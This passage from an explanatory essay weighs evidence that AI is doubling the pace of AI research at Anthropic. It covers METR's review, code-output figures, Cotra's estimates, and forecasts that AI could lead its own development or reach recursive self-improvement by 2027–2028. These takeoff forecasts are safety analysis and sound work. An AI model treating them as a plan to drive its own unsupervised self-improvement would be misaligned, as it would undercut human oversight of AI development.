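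Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR could say what kinds of evidence were missing, and reports that much of the missing evidence was ambiguous. The 80% guess is especially hard to assess because Anthropic removed the reasons for it.

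Anthropic had been more cautious in public, saying in August that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled the pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the same document had a central estimate just below two, which the company thought more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, but it matters to Anthropic because its safety policy treats a doubling of progress through AI as a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the policy's early-warning threshold.

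METR's finding is also limited because it comes from tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and more data from Anthropic's benchmarks would not remove this limit. Agents do much worse when they have to invent a method, as in InnovationEval, or answer an open question. Chan and Huamani quote METR's view that AI couldn't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they had seen early signs of such contributions.

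Of the five claims, METR's measurement addresses the one about how fast the product improved. Anthropic changed its models, staff, computing power and methods between the two periods, so the comparison has the same problem as a run in which the improver and the system change together. A swap test inside the company would give one team of researchers last year's model and another team this year's, with the same starting system and chips for both. No public report describes such a test at a leading company.

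### Code written by Claude

Anthropic has published more direct figures on how much work its models do. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company adds to its shared codebase. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

Engineers' productivity rose less than their output of code. Anthropic itself says that the eightfold figure is almost certainly an overstatement, because it measures quantity and not quality. Engineers also ask for code that they wouldn't have thought worth writing before, when code takes less effort to write. Writing code is also only part of their job. If it took half of an engineer's time and now takes an eighth as long, the whole job goes only 1.8 times as fast, even if checking the extra code takes no time. METR nevertheless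 argues in a note that an eightfold rise in code plausibly means that researchers are more than twice as productive.

Staff surveys are not much more reliable. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a survey that Anthropic had used to argue that the risk from its models was low, and concluded that the answers provided little evidence. It criticised the sample size and the wording, and pointed out that people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a METR trial published in 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Those programmers used much weaker models than today's, so the trial is better evidence about self-reports than about what AI can now do.

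In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra works backwards from METR's result to estimate how much AI must be helping each researcher. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment.

First, progress comes from both better software and more training compute. If each normally supplies half, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, since ½ + 3 × ½ = 2. If software normally supplies two-thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty.

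Second, researchers need experiments as well as ideas. If the two matter equally, software progress rises with the square root of the researchers' speed, so researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast to make progress two to three times as fast.

Third, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra's rough guess is that by November this help was as useful to the staff as being able to think, read, type and do everything else about ten times as fast. Anthropic's employees informally put the figure at about 12 times.

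The agreement between 10 and 12 is weaker evidence than it looks, because such reports are so unreliable. The second step also depends heavily on how much experiments matter. If computing makes up two-thirds of research effort, as in the estimate that divided r by three, the researchers would have to work 8 to 27 times as fast.

Those numbers are hard to reconcile with some earlier judgements. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers a smaller claim, that AI was as useful as making the staff work four times as fast, and calls it very unlikely. AI may have come to help researchers much more than Redwood expected, METR's benchmarks may exaggerate how much faster progress has become, or AI may have caused less of the acceleration than METR thinks. Better thinking may also make up for a shortage of experiments more easily than Cotra's formula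 allows.

### A faster pace or an ever faster one

A company that doubles its rate of progress may stay at that rate. If the gains compound, the rate keeps rising. The table compares these two cases, starting from one unit of progress a year. The compounding column assumes the rate doubles every year.

| | Old pace | One-time doubling | Compounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in year 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
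| Progress in year 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Progress in year 3 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Progress in year 4 | 1 | 2 | 16 |
| Total | 4 | 8 | 30 |

The last two columns are the same in the first year. METR's comparison covers about one year of faster progress, so it can't distinguish between them.

The acceleration might be a single jump, after which progress returns to its old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says Anthropic's public models could support that view, since they fit the old pace except for a jump when the company introduced Mythos. Mowshowitz argues that the unreleased models rule it out, because including them raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. Those models make a single jump less likely, but they are too few and too recent to rule it out.

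A change in training methods could also cause a temporary speed-up. *METR Time Horizons* notes that the length of the tasks AI systems can finish was growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027 because developers had been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning from a small share of their computing, and they can't keep expanding it that fast once it takes up a sizeable share.

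In Cotra's third step, however, an improver can keep getting better while the company's progress stays at its new speed, so Chen, Zhu and Zheng's fifth claim could be true without an intelligence explosion. For progress to keep speeding up, r also has to be above 1.

The September calculation by Cunningham and colleagues that the loop was probably not yet sustaining itself is therefore compatible with METR's result, because AI can double the pace of research and still fall short of what further acceleration requires. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year. However, Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version, and the absence of an obvious bottleneck isn't evidence that r is above 1.

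### What forecasters infer

METR's report surprised many people who follow the subject closely, including some at METR. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. If the true figure is near two, that forecast was much too low. If it is 1.4, and AI is responsible for most but not all of the extra speed, the forecast was about right.

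The forecasts with the shortest timelines assume that the acceleration compounds. If it does, Cotra says, a simple extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year, much sooner than most outside researchers had projected. Mowshowitz thinks full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extended the trend in the share of Anthropic's research that Claude does. On that trend, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and do nearly all of it by the end of that year. This projection assumes that the remaining tasks are no harder to automate than earlier ones, and the tests of open-ended research give some reason to doubt that.

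*Takeoff Forecast*, published in 2025 as part of a scenario called AI 2027, gives a detailed method for such forecasts. It sets out milestones in AI research ability, estimates how long people alone would take to get from each one to the next, and then simulates how much AI would shorten that time. If people would need 20 years and AI makes the research ten times as fast, the step takes two years, or less if the speed-up grows along the way. The method makes its assumptions easy to see, but the estimates of human research time and of AI's speed-up are both matters of judgement. According to Mowshowitz, the acceleration that METR found is several months ahead of the AI 2027 timeline.

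Clark puts the chance of AI building its own successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, but he didn't expect it in 2026. He thought a model might train its successor from start to finish within a year or two, probably at first with models well below the leading ones, because the best models cost much more and depend on the work of a great many people. Clark has also called the 2028 event recursive self-improvement, but the improvements need not compound. A model could train a successor without human help, and that successor could be no better at training the next one.

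Other experts are more doubtful that progress will accelerate dramatically. At their 2025 workshop, Toner and colleagues found no agreement on how likely this was, but they concluded that the possibility was serious enough to prepare for. The workshop took place before most of the acceleration that METR measured.

Much of the disagreement about dates is about how long the pace of progress will keep rising. Suppose a milestone is ten years away at the old pace. If the pace has doubled and stays there, the milestone arrives in five years. If the pace doubles again every year, as in the table, it arrives in two and a half.
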